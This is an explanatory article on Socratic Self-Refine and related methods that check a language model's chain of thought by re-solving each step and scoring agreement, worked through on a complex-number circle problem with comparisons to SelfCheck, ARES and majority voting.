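# Checking a language model's reasoning by re-solving each step

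## Chains of thought, repeated sampling and confidence in a single step

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually work through a hard question in writing before they answer it. Re-solving checks that written reasoning without outside help. A program splits the reasoning into small questions, each paired with the model's answer, then asks the same model each question several more times with the old answer hidden. If the new answers match the old one, the step gets a high confidence score. If they differ from each other or agree on a different answer, it gets a low score. *SSR* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores in a method for improving answers called Socratic Self-Refine. The idea grew out of an earlier discovery about asking a model the same question many times.

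### Sampling, chains of thought and the majority vote

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities, and the software then draws one token at random according to them. This drawing is sampling, and because of it the same question can get different answers on different occasions. A setting called the temperature controls how often the draw departs from the likeliest token. If $\ell_i$ is the number for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the token's probability is

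$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/T)}.$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature $T = 1$. The probabilities become roughly 0.94 and 0.06 at $T = 0.5$, and roughly 0.67 and 0.33 at $T = 2$. In the limit as $T$ approaches zero, the model always chooses the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples before each question for the model to imitate. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B set a record on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems used in most of the later research.

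In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains per question instead of one, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7. Their method, self-consistency, ignores the reasoning and takes the most common final answer. In one of their examples, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. The greedy chain subtracts 20 from 60 and answers 40. Two sampled chains also account for the last 15 miles and reach the correct answer, 25, through different steps. If five samples ended in 25, 40, 25, 45 and 25, the vote would return 25, with an agreement of three out of five, or 0.6.

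Sampling several chains of thought and taking the most common answer relies on sound reasoning tending to converge on one answer while mistakes lead to many different ones. On GSM8K, this vote raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples behind the winning answer rose and fell with accuracy, so they proposed it as a measure of the model's uncertainty. When they weighted each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the chain, adjusted for length, accuracy was 74.1%, no better than with plain counting. The model had given its right and wrong chains nearly the same probability, so agreement across samples provided information about correctness that the probability of a single chain did not.

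### Why one score for the whole answer is too coarse

Agreement on the final answer gives one number per question, but a mistake can occur at any step in the chain. If a chain has ten independent steps and each is right 97% of the time, all ten are right with probability $0.97^{10}$, or about 0.74. About a quarter of such chains therefore contain a mistake, and even with a perfectly accurate score of 0.74, the reader would still have to search all ten steps to find it.

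An answer can also be right by luck. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to find the difference between the probability of rolling more than 3 on a die and the probability of rolling two even numbers in a row. The correct calculation is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. ChatGPT counted two numbers above 3 instead of three, and three pairs of even numbers instead of nine, so it calculated 1/3 − 1/12, which is also 1/4. A vote on final answers would count this chain as correct.

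Scoring individual steps is difficult because a step can follow correctly from an earlier step that is false. *SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) handles this with conditional correctness, which counts a step as right if it is right on the assumption that everything before it is right. In the paper's worked example, a model correctly derives the equation $6x = x^2 + y^2$ but then completes the square wrongly, which gives a circle of radius 3/2 instead of 3. The next two steps read off the radius and compute an area of $9\pi/4$ instead of $9\pi$. Both results are false, but the steps are conditionally correct, so only the step that completes the square counts as wrong. If every step in a chain is conditionally correct and the last one answers the question, the whole chain is correct.

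### Asking a model whether its own work is right

The obvious way to check a chain of thought is to ask a language model whether it is correct. A model used this way is called a model judge. Its verdict can also be a number. For example, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) uses the probability that the model assigns to "True" rather than "False" when it judges its own answer.

Asking a model to check a whole chain of reasoning hardly worked in 2023. Ling and colleagues took 50 sound and 50 flawed ChatGPT chains from each of six datasets and asked ChatGPT whether the reasoning was correct. Without worked examples in the prompt, it passed 96 to 100% of the sound chains and 94 to 98% of the flawed ones. Miao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on a set of multiple-choice maths problems and found that its checks of whole solutions were 55.0% accurate, where guessing would score 50%.

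Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, asked which part of self-correction was failing. They collected 2,186 chains that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five tasks with clear rules, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake in each. For four of the tasks, people without special expertise did the marking and agreed almost perfectly. The researchers then asked five models to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, answering correctly 52.9% of the time. Asking about each step separately lowered accuracy on flawless chains. Tyen and colleagues suspect that every extra query adds another chance of a false alarm, which is a concern for any method that checks step by step.

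To test correction separately, the researchers told PaLM 2 where the mistake was. The procedure kept everything before the wrong step, resampled that step at temperature 1 until it differed from the original (with at most eight tries), and let the model finish the chain. Depending on the task, this corrected 18 to 44% of the wrong answers and made 0 to 11% of the right ones wrong. Resampling a random step corrected only 5 to 22% and made 7 to 16% wrong. Knowing the location therefore helps a good deal, but "can correct them" is still a generous title, since PaLM 2 left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected on every task.

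Models have since become much better at finding errors, at least in mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of task and scores models by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on flawed and flawless chains. With extended thinking, GPT-5.5 scored 80.1 and Gemini-3.8-flash 84.4 on a mathematics benchmark, but they averaged 58.9 and 64.4 across nine fields of science and logic. Models also no longer fail only by overlooking errors. Without extended thinking, GPT-5.5 blamed a step before the first error in 41.7% of the flawed chains and missed the first error in 18.1%.

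Those chains came from a mixture of models, and models are worse at judging their own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 open models, found that judges were biased towards accepting wrong solutions that they or closely related models had written. The bias was larger in models that were better at solving problems. A second check also added little for the newer reasoning models, possibly because they already check while they solve. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1 to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small models answering questions about medical images accepted an average of 71.0% of their own wrong answers. However, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small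 models judge their own solutions far more accurately after explicit training in doing so.

Whether models can fix a known error seems less settled. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when shown where the error was. These models are small by current standards, and the leading ones probably do better.

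Re-solving is usually compared with two other approaches. In Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model criticises its whole solution in words and then rewrites it, often for several rounds. Shi and colleagues object that criticising the whole solution often fails to identify the step that needs repair.

A process reward model is a separate model trained, often on human labels, to grade individual reasoning steps. Sun and colleagues tested thirteen, and the best scored 78.3 in mathematics but averaged only 37.4 in science and logic.

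### What makes a confidence score good

A confidence score can be calibrated and still be useless for finding errors. A score is calibrated if each value matches the fraction of steps that are right, so that about 80% of the steps scored 0.8 are right. It discriminates if right steps score higher than wrong ones. If a model gets 97% of its steps right, a checker that gives every step 0.97 is perfectly calibrated but will never find an error. Another checker might give every right step 0.3 and every wrong step 0.2, which is terrible calibration but perfect discrimination. Choosing which step to repair requires discrimination, while calibration matters more for deciding whether an answer is safe to use.

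The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. Precision and recall apply once someone chooses a threshold and flags every step scoring below it as a suspected error. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that are flagged.

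Suppose a checker scores six steps. The four right steps score 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and the two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The right step scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of a right and a wrong step (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A threshold of 0.5 flags the steps that scored 0.4 and 0.2. One of those two is wrong, so precision is 1/2, and one of the two errors is flagged, so recall is also 1/2. A threshold of 0.7 also flags the wrong step that scored 0.6, which raises precision to 2/3 and recall to 1.

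Some papers reverse these definitions and treat correct work as the thing to find. Lu and colleagues, for example, define precision as the share of accepted solutions that are right. Precision, unlike the AUROC, depends on how common errors are. If 30 steps in 1,000 are wrong, a checker that flags 80% of the wrong steps and 10% of the right ones raises 24 true alarms and 97 false ones.

### Answering again instead of judging

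In re-solving, the model answers the step's question afresh several times instead of judging the existing answer, and the score depends on how many of the new answers match the old one. This is self-consistency applied to a single step. It assumes the earlier steps are correct, so the score estimates conditional correctness. Miao and colleagues, who had a model redo each step once and compare the results, gave two reasons to prefer this to direct checking. The text that models learn from contains far more solving than checking, and an attempt made without seeing the old one should be less likely to repeat its mistake. Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that factors the equation $x^2 - 13x + 24 = 0$ as $(x-3)(x-8) = 0$, which is wrong because 3 and 8 add up to 11, not 13. Of three new attempts, one repeats the error and the others give $(x-4)(x-6)$ and $(x-2)(x-12)$. None is right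 (no pair of whole numbers works), but the disagreement is enough to flag the step. The method relies on errors differing between attempts, which doesn't always happen. When the medical-image models of Jin and colleagues tried again with the wrong answer hidden, they made the same error, or a compatible one, in 79.0% of cases.

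## How a chain is split, re-solved and scored

Socratic Self-Refine splits a solution into steps, re-solves them and then repairs the lowest-scoring one. The circle problem Miao and colleagues used to explain conditional correctness is short enough to follow through every stage.

The problem is to find the area inside the closed curve formed by the complex numbers $z$ for which the real part of $1/z$ is $1/6$. The model writes $z = x + yi$, finds that the real part of $1/z$ is $x/(x^2+y^2)$, sets this equal to $1/6$ and rearranges to $6x = x^2 + y^2$. It then completes the square incorrectly, getting $(x-\frac{3}{2})^2 + y^2 = \frac{9}{4}$ instead of $(x-3)^2 + y^2 = 9$, which makes the area $9\pi/4$ instead of $9\pi$. Multiplying out the model's version gives $3x = x^2 + y^2$, so the model lost a factor of two.

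### Splitting the chain into questions and answers

The decomposition prompt contains the original question and the complete solution. From these, the model must write "atomic" sub-questions that are precise and answerable from the solution or from earlier sub-answers. Each sub-answer must be an exact expression, such as 1/3 or π, because rounded values are harder to compare later. The list ends at the final answer, and the model returns it as JSON, a text format that a program can read. The circle solution might split into the six steps below. The sub-questions are invented, and the sub-answers come from the model's chain.

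| Step | Sub-question | Sub-answer in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the real part of $1/z$ if $z = x + yi$? | $x/(x^2+y^2)$ |
| 2 | What equation results from setting it equal to 1/6? | $x/(x^2+y^2) = 1/6$ |
| 3 | What is that equation without fractions? | $6x = x^2+y^2$ |
| 4 | What is it after completing the square? | $(x-\frac{3}{2})^2+y^2 = \frac{9}{4}$ |
| 5 | What is the radius of this circle? | $3/2$ |
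| 6 | What is the area inside it? | $9\pi/4$ |

A chain can be split correctly in more than one way. Without step 1, the table would still represent the solution, but in less detail. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues limited the number of steps by telling the model to pick out the most important milestones. With a limit of one step, only the original question remains, and the method becomes a majority vote on final answers. Shi and colleagues expect models to extract steps reliably because models are good at summarising, although individual cases show that the extraction can go wrong.

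Splitting the chain also separates two things that a model does when it reasons. Let $Q$ be the original question, $q_t$ and $a_t$ the sub-question and sub-answer of step $t$, and $s_{<t}$ all the steps before it. The probability that the model produces a particular sequence of $T$ steps is

$$P(q_1,a_1,\ldots,q_T,a_T \mid Q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\underbrace{P(q_t \mid Q, s_{<t})}_{\text{planning}}\;\underbrace{P(a_t \mid q_t, Q, s_{<t})}_{\text{execution}}.$$

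The planning term is the probability that the model asks this sub-question next, and the execution term is the probability that it gives this sub-answer once it has asked. Re-solving keeps the sub-question fixed, so it tests only execution. Suppose the circle chain had found the correct radius of 3 but then asked for the circumference instead of the area. The re-solves would agree on $6\pi$, and every step would score highly even though the chain answers the wrong question.

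A program could also sample new sub-questions and search through many solution paths. Shi and colleagues thought this might work less well, because developers don't usually train models to propose the next sub-question.

### Answering each question again

To re-solve a step, the program gives the model the original question, all the earlier sub-questions with their answers, and the sub-question to answer. It leaves out that sub-question's original answer, everything after it, and the original prose. The instructions state that the earlier steps "perfectly represent the reasoning process of the solution" and tell the model not to go beyond the current sub-question.

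The program runs this prompt $M$ times to build the reference set. In the worked example that Shi and colleagues print, each step has five new answers. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 for GPT-4.1-nano and 1.0 for GPT-5-mini. If $\hat a_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th new answer at step $t$, the step score is

$$c_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[a_t=\hat a_{t,i}],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the new answer equals the old one and 0 if it doesn't. This fraction of matches estimates the execution term, so it measures how readily the model gives this sub-answer again, not whether the sub-answer is right.

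Here is an invented reference set for the circle problem, with $M = 5$. At steps 1, 2 and 3, all five new answers match the old ones, so each step scores 1. At step 4, four re-solves produce $(x-3)^2+y^2=9$ and one repeats the old mistake, so the score is 1/5, or 0.2. At step 5, all five get the radius 3/2 from the equation in the prompt. At step 6, all five compute $\pi(3/2)^2 = 9\pi/4$. Both steps score 1 although both results are false.

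Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used factual questions to test whether hiding an old answer keeps a model from repeating it. The model, Llama 65B, drafted an answer, wrote questions to check the draft, answered them and revised the draft. In one example, the draft listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. One check question was where she was born, and the model answered Chicago and removed her from the list.

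On 56 list questions of this type, 17% of the names in ordinary answers were correct. The share rose to 29% when the model answered the check questions with the draft still in the prompt, and to 36% when it answered them in a separate prompt without the draft. When each check question had its own prompt, the share was 32%. On 55 harder list questions, the four figures were 12, 15, 21 and 22%, in the same order. Removing the draft helped on both sets, but separating the check questions from each other made no consistent difference. These were small tests of factual recall with one model from 2023, so they are better evidence that removing the draft helps than of how much it would help in mathematics.

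*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to mathematics, using two to four check questions per solution, again answered without the draft. Socratic Self-Refine turns the entire solution into questions, but hides less of it, because the prompt for each re-solve still includes all the earlier steps.

### Steps that follow from a false premise

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls steps like 5 and 6, which are conditionally correct but depend on a wrong earlier step, accumulation errors. It calls step 4, which contains the mistake, a native error.

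Their method has a model list each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. The model then checks each step's arithmetic on its own and its logic against those premises. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and marks every valid step that depends on a wrong one. In the circle chain, step 5 depends on step 4, and step 6 depends on step 5, so both would be marked. A similar pass could follow re-solving, but Socratic Self-Refine doesn't include one.

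ARES, a method from You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, builds the doubt about earlier steps into the score itself. A model estimates the probability that each claim follows from the claims accepted so far. The program then accepts the claim with that probability and moves on to the next one. It repeats the whole pass many times with fresh random draws and averages the estimates. In symbols, the score of claim $k$ is

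$$\tau_k=\sum_{\alpha} P(\alpha)\,E(C_\alpha, C_k),$$

where $\alpha$ is one possible selection of earlier claims, $P(\alpha)$ is the probability of ending up with that selection, and $E(C_\alpha, C_k)$ is the estimated probability that claim $k$ follows from it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives the false equation at step 4 a probability of 0.1. The program then accepts it in about a tenth of the passes. The radius of 3/2 follows with certainty in those passes and not at all in the others, so it also scores 0.1. The area depends on the radius, so it scores 0.1 too, whereas re-solving gives both the radius and the area a score of 1.

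You et al. report that ARES detected errors in long synthetic chains with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 90.3%, 27.6 points better than the next-best method. On PRMBench, a collection of reasoning chains with labelled errors, ARES did no better than a plain model judge (64.0% against 64.3% with GPT-4o-mini).

The high scores at steps 5 and 6 make it easier to find the step that needs repair. They leave step 4 as the only step that looks wrong, and correcting it also changes the radius and the area. But a reader who took the high score at step 6 to mean that the area is right would be mistaken.

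This assumes that the model uses the false premise when it re-solves the later steps, but it may not. The correct equation from step 3 is still in the prompt at step 5, and a capable model could detect that the next line doesn't follow from it and answer 3 instead of 3/2. If three of the five re-solves did this, step 5 would score 0.4. The low score would be a useful warning, but it would no longer estimate conditional correctness. If step 5 scored lower than step 4, the program would prompt the model to correct the radius, and the model would have to find the faulty equation on its own during the rewrite.

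### A rating in place of a count

Counting matches requires a program that recognises when two answers are the same. This is hard because $(x-3)^2+y^2=9$ and $x^2+y^2=6x$, for example, describe the same circle, and a re-solve may also state its answer in a full sentence. Shi and colleagues tried to restrict sub-answers to mathematical expressions that software could compare, but the models didn't follow the restriction consistently.

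In practice, a rating from the model therefore replaces the fraction. The prompt contains the old sub-answer and the reference set, and the model returns a number from 0 to 5. A 0 means the sub-answer matches none of the new answers, and a 5 means it matches them perfectly. The prompt doesn't define the values in between. Step 4 of the circle problem, with one match in five, would naturally get a 1, but the model may scale its rating differently.

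The rating prompt leaves out the original question, the sub-question and the rest of the chain. Shi and colleagues assume that a model can judge whether two expressions are equivalent from the expressions alone, and the shorter prompt also takes less compute. Although they don't mention it, a model that can't see the problem also has little opportunity to solve it again and rate the sub-answer against its own solution, so the rating stays closer to a measure of agreement.

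If the model can't decide, it returns −1, which means only that the comparison failed. A program that treated −1 as an ordinary score would always rank that step lowest and send it for repair. Whole-number ratings also produce ties, and the published algorithm has no rule for breaking them.

### Repairing the weakest step

The program picks the step with the lowest score and takes the most common answer in that step's reference set as the new sub-answer. In the circle example, it picks step 4 and the equation $(x-3)^2+y^2=9$. It then inserts the old and new sub-answers into a short first-person remark, which begins with "Wait" and says that, on reflection, the answer to this sub-question should be the new one.

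The rewriting prompt contains the original instructions, the complete old solution and this remark. The model re-evaluates its reasoning and solves the whole problem again. If it uses the new equation, it will find a radius of 3 and an area of $9\pi$. The next round splits this new solution into steps.

The prompt uses ordinary prose instead of the list of sub-questions because developers train models on prose solutions, and an unfamiliar format might disrupt the model's reasoning. Shi and colleagues also tried cutting the solution off at the faulty step and having the model continue from there. This used less text but lowered accuracy. They suggest that the later part of a solution contains useful context even after a mistake.

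Finding a suspicious step is easier than correcting it. In the earlier factoring example, $x^2 - 13x + 24 = 0$, a vote among the three wrong re-solves has no majority and can't produce the correct answer. The rewrite would then begin with a false but confidently worded correction, which the model would have to reject. Shi and colleagues rely on models being able to withstand some bad feedback like this.

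Each round proposes a new answer for only one step, so a chain with several independent mistakes may need several rounds. When every step has a perfect score, the published algorithm still selects a step and prompts for a rewrite, even if the "corrected" sub-answer is identical to the old one.

### The linear, adaptive and plan-checking versions

The linear version, SSR-Lin, splits the reasoning chain into steps, re-solves each step and rewrites the chain in every round. Shi and colleagues used three rounds. SSR-Lin is the simplest version but uses the most compute, because it re-solves every step even when the mistake is obvious.

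The adaptive version, SSR-Ada, tries Self-Refine first. A model judge criticises the whole solution and rates it from 0 to 5, where 5 means complete certainty that it is correct. If the rating is below 5, the model rewrites the solution using the criticism, and the round ends. If the rating is 5, the program re-solves the steps in case the judge missed a mistake. This takes some extra computation if the solution is right and gives a second chance to correct it if it is wrong. However, if the judge rates a correct solution below 5, the model rewrites it in that round without re-solving its steps.

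SSR-Plan adds one check before the first adaptive round. The model condenses its solution into a high-level plan, judges whether the plan is adequate, and revises the plan and the solution once if it isn't. This check is meant to catch mistakes in the planning terms, such as the question about the circumference in the circle chain.

To justify checking the plan separately, Shi and colleagues assume that the sub-questions don't depend on earlier sub-answers. The product then simplifies to

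$$P(q_1,\ldots,q_T \mid Q)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t \mid q_t, Q, s_{<t}),$$

with one term for the whole plan followed by the execution terms. The assumption suits a routine problem like the circle better than a problem in which an intermediate result determines what to ask next. A model that finds no real solution to an equation, for instance, would have to change its plan halfway through.

### One score for the whole chain

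Some uses, such as choosing among several solutions, require a single score for the whole solution. The simplest option is the minimum of the step scores, on the reasoning that a chain is only as good as its weakest step. The other main option is the mean logarithm, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log c_t$, which ranks chains in the same order as the geometric mean of their step scores.

With the fractions from the invented example, the minimum is 0.2. The mean logarithm is $\ln(0.2)/6$, or about −0.27, which gives a geometric mean of 0.76. If the same solution had twelve steps and the other eleven all scored 1, the minimum would still be 0.2, but the geometric mean would rise to 0.87. Averaging can therefore hide one bad step in a long chain. With the minimum, a single mistaken low rating is enough to give a correct chain a low score, and longer chains have more opportunities for such a mistake. The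 logarithm has no finite value at zero, so a program that uses it has to replace scores of 0 with a small positive number, and the result depends on which number it uses.

### SelfCheck, the forerunner

SelfCheck, which Miao and colleagues built two years before Socratic Self-Refine, uses four separate prompts for each step. None of them includes the conversation from the previous prompts, so the model redoes the step without the original version in its context.

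In target extraction, the model gets the question and the solution up to and including the step, and describes what the step does. For the faulty step in the circle problem, it wrote that the step completes the square to put the equation into the standard form of a circle. The prompt limits the description to one short sentence with no copying, which keeps the old result from reaching the new attempt.

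In the next stage, information collection, the program numbers the question's sentences and the earlier steps, and the model selects those from which the step being checked directly follows. In this example, it selected only the step containing $6x = x^2+y^2$.

The step regeneration prompt combines the target with the selected information. An optional extra prompt, run on the complete solution, supplies definitions of the variables. The model derived $(x-3)^2+y^2=9$ from this material. One line of its working needlessly added and subtracted 9 on both sides, but the resulting equation was correct.

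In result comparison, the model decides whether the new version of the step "supports", "contradicts" or "is not directly related to" the conclusion of the old one, and a program searches the last line of the reply for these words. In the circle problem, the centres and radii differed, so the result was "contradicts". The "not directly related" option is necessary because two valid attempts can reach different results. For example, there may be several acceptable ways to simplify an equation.

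SelfCheck combines the results of all the steps into one score for the solution. If $n_{-}$ steps have a contradiction and $n_0$ have an unrelated result, the formula is

$$w=\frac{2}{1+\exp(n_{-}+0.3\,n_0)}.$$

With no failed checks, the exponential equals 1 and $w = 1$. One contradiction gives $2/(1+e) \approx 0.54$, and one unrelated result gives $2/(1+e^{0.3}) \approx 0.85$. Two contradictions give 0.24. Unrelated results add up, so four of them give 0.46, a lower score than one contradiction gives.

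The steps after the mistake in the circle problem would probably pass, because their regeneration prompts would contain the false equation or the false radius as a premise. If the correct early steps also passed, the solution would have one contradiction and a score of 0.54, which does not mean a 54% chance of being right. Miao and colleagues fixed the weights of 1 and 0.3 in advance and used them for every dataset. They deliberately left the number of successful checks out of the formula, because otherwise a solution could score higher just by being longer.

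SelfCheck scores solutions without rewriting them, and its main use is to weight the votes of several solutions to the same question. If one solution answers $9\pi/4$ with a score of 0.54 and another answers $9\pi$ with a score of 1, the correct answer, $9\pi$, wins what would otherwise be a tie. But two solutions that answer $9\pi/4$ with scores of 0.54 each would have a combined weight of 1.08 and narrowly outvote the correct one.

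### How the two designs differ

| | Socratic Self-Refine | SelfCheck |
|---|---|---|
| What the model has to do | Answer a sub-question | Achieve a target described in one sentence |
| Earlier material in the prompt | The original question and all earlier steps | Only the sentences and steps selected as relevant |
| New attempts per step | Several (five in the printed example) | One |
| Comparison | A rating from 0 to 5, based on the answers alone | Supports, contradicts or unrelated, based on the full text of both versions |
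| Use of the result | Choose a step and rewrite the solution | Weight or filter complete solutions |

The number of attempts to re-solve each step matters most when those attempts are unreliable. Suppose a model redoes a correct step correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent. With one attempt per step, a flawless chain of eight steps has a $1-0.9^8$, or 57%, chance of at least one false contradiction. If a step counted as failed only when at least three of five attempts contradicted it, the chance would fall to about 7%. More attempts help much less if the model makes the same mistake each time.

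Selecting only the relevant material reduces distraction and makes the model less likely to redo the whole problem, but the selection may omit something the step needs. Miao and colleagues found that models usually select very accurately, but they give no figures. On a similar task, Mukherjee and colleagues found that GPT-4o identified 94% of the necessary premises in grade-school problems and 90% in competition problems, while Qwen 2.5 7B identified only 64% and 60%. The weaker model would therefore often redo a step without all the information it needs. Socratic Self-Refine avoids this problem by including everything. Its decomposition prompt requests a list of the steps each sub-question depends on, but the output format has no field for the list, and the algorithm doesn't use it.

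SelfCheck's comparison prompt includes the working, so the model can identify why two results differ and declare them unrelated. Socratic Self-Refine bases its rating only on the answers, so it can't distinguish a wrong answer from a correct answer to a slightly different reading of the sub-question.

A third design uses no sub-question. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied whether the wording of long reasoning chains reflects the model's confidence. For each step, they gave the model the question and the original chain up to that point, then sampled ten continuations of up to 200 tokens. The step's score is the fraction of continuations that a judge considers consistent with the original step.

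This avoids faulty decompositions and works on long chains that don't divide clearly into questions. But without a question or target, a continuation can take a different, equally valid route. For example, after $6x=x^2+y^2$, a model could switch to polar coordinates and never complete the square. A score may then be low because there are several good ways to continue. In Shi and colleagues' terms, such a score reflects uncertainty about planning as well as execution.

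### Counting the model calls

With six steps and $M = 5$, one round of re-solving takes 38 calls: 1 for the decomposition, 30 for the re-solves, 6 for the ratings and 1 for the rewrite. In general, a round with $T$ steps takes $T(M+1)+2$ calls. If the number of steps stays the same, three linear rounds on a six-step solution take 114 calls, or 115 including the one that produced the original solution.

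The calls need different amounts of compute. A rating needs only a short prompt, while a rewrite prompt includes the complete old solution and the model must produce a new one. Each re-solve generates a short answer, but its prompt repeats all the earlier steps. For six steps, the 30 re-solve prompts contain 75 copies of earlier steps, and this number grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. Waiting time grows more slowly because each re-solve uses the original sub-answers as context, not the results of other re-solves. All 30 can therefore run at the same time, followed by all 6 ratings. A round has four stages that must happen in order, however many steps the chain has.

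The adaptive version often takes far fewer calls. If the judge finds fault with the solution, the round takes two calls, one for the criticism and one for the rewrite. If the judge finds no fault, the round takes 39, the judge's call plus the 38. A judge that approves nearly every solution therefore saves almost no calls.

SelfCheck needs four calls per step, or 32 for the eight steps of the original circle solution, plus one if it extracts variable definitions. A round of Socratic Self-Refine on six steps takes about as many calls, but SelfCheck makes only one new attempt at each step. Gani and colleagues need ten continuations per step before any judging, which is too many for long chains, so they score at most 20 steps per chain, always including the first and the last. This limits each chain to 200 continuations. The number of passes ARES makes through a chain depends on the precision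 required. You and colleagues prove a bound by which scoring six steps to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 275 passes, although passes that arrive at the same premises can share a judgement. The bound covers only the random error of the averaging, so if the model misjudges whether a step follows from its premises, further passes will repeat the mistake.

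## What agreement can and cannot show in theory

Re-solving a step more times makes its score more precise, but the score measures only how often the model reaches the same result. Whether that agreement indicates correctness depends on how the model makes mistakes.

### What the step score estimates

Hold one step's prompt fixed, and let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that a re-solve ends in the answer $a$. Each re-solve then matches the original sub-answer $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t)$, so the expected step score is

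$$E[c_t]=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}P(\hat a_{t,i}=a_t)=\pi(a_t).$$

This probability is the sub-answer's recurrence rate. It depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature, and its formula does not include the true answer. If the model reproduces an equation in a fifth of its attempts, the expected score is 0.2 whether the equation is right or wrong.

The score depends partly on the sampling temperature. For a sub-answer of one token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 could raise the expected score from 0.8 to 0.94 without any change to the model. With greedy decoding, all the re-solves would give the same answer, so every score would be 0 or 1.

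Whole answers can also agree without being correct. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) points out that a model can give the same answer in every sample and be wrong each time. *CITE* (2026) provides a statistical test of whether a particular answer is more probable than each alternative. An answer that passes is very likely the model's most probable answer, but it may still be false.

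The comparison also has a small mismatch. The original sub-answer comes from a prose solution, while the re-solves come from a prompt that lists sub-questions and their answers. If the model answers differently in the second format, that difference will also affect the score.

### Five assumptions behind the usual reading

To read a high recurrence rate as confidence that a step is correct, one has to assume the following.

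1. The extracted steps match the chain. Shi and colleagues assume that every solution is equivalent to some sequence of sub-questions and sub-answers, and that the model can recover it. They acknowledge that the extraction can be noisy, particularly when a sub-question is ambiguous. If the model tidies up a mistake while extracting the steps, the re-solves will confirm a solution that it never wrote.
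2. The sub-questions are the right ones to ask. A correct answer to an irrelevant question recurs just as reliably as a correct answer to a useful one.
3. The earlier steps are right. Otherwise the re-solves can agree on a result that follows correctly from a false premise.
4. Wrong answers scatter. A wrong sub-answer must recur less often than right ones usually do.
5. The comparison recognises matches. If it treats two forms of one equation as different, sound steps get low scores. If it treats different equations as the same, mistakes get high ones.

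If any of these fails, re-solving the step more times doesn't help. A thousand answers are no better than five if they answer the wrong question or start from a false premise.

Even if all five hold, the lowest step score generally overstates the chance that the whole chain is right, because the other steps can fail too.

Treating agreement as evidence of correctness depends mostly on the assumption that wrong answers scatter, and majority voting works for the same reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a majority vote can find the right answer even when only 30% of the samples contain it, provided that the wrong answers are diverse. For example, if the other 70% is split evenly among seven wrong answers, the right answer wins with enough samples. If one wrong answer has a probability of 40%, the vote settles on that answer instead.

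### When frequency matches the chance of being right

The formula does not include the truth, but training can connect a model's answer frequencies to the truth. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied when this happens. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right. In a calibrated model, the two match.

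Their explanation starts with base models, which developers train only to predict text. Suppose such a model gives its leading answer a 70% probability on some group of questions, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. Making those answers less likely would improve the model's predictions, and the change is simple enough that training should produce it. But the adjustment begins with the first token, so the model has to predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve its predictions. They conjecture that training leads to this state, and support the conjecture with weaker theorems and experiments.

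In more than 650 experiments, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Calibration often broke down in models further trained to follow instructions, usually towards overconfidence. It also broke down in mathematics when models wrote a chain of thought, since they could not predict where the reasoning would lead. Base models were underconfident on grade-school problems, where their most common answer was almost always right but made up too small a share of the samples. Instruction-trained models were overconfident on harder problems, where their samples agreed more than their accuracy justified.

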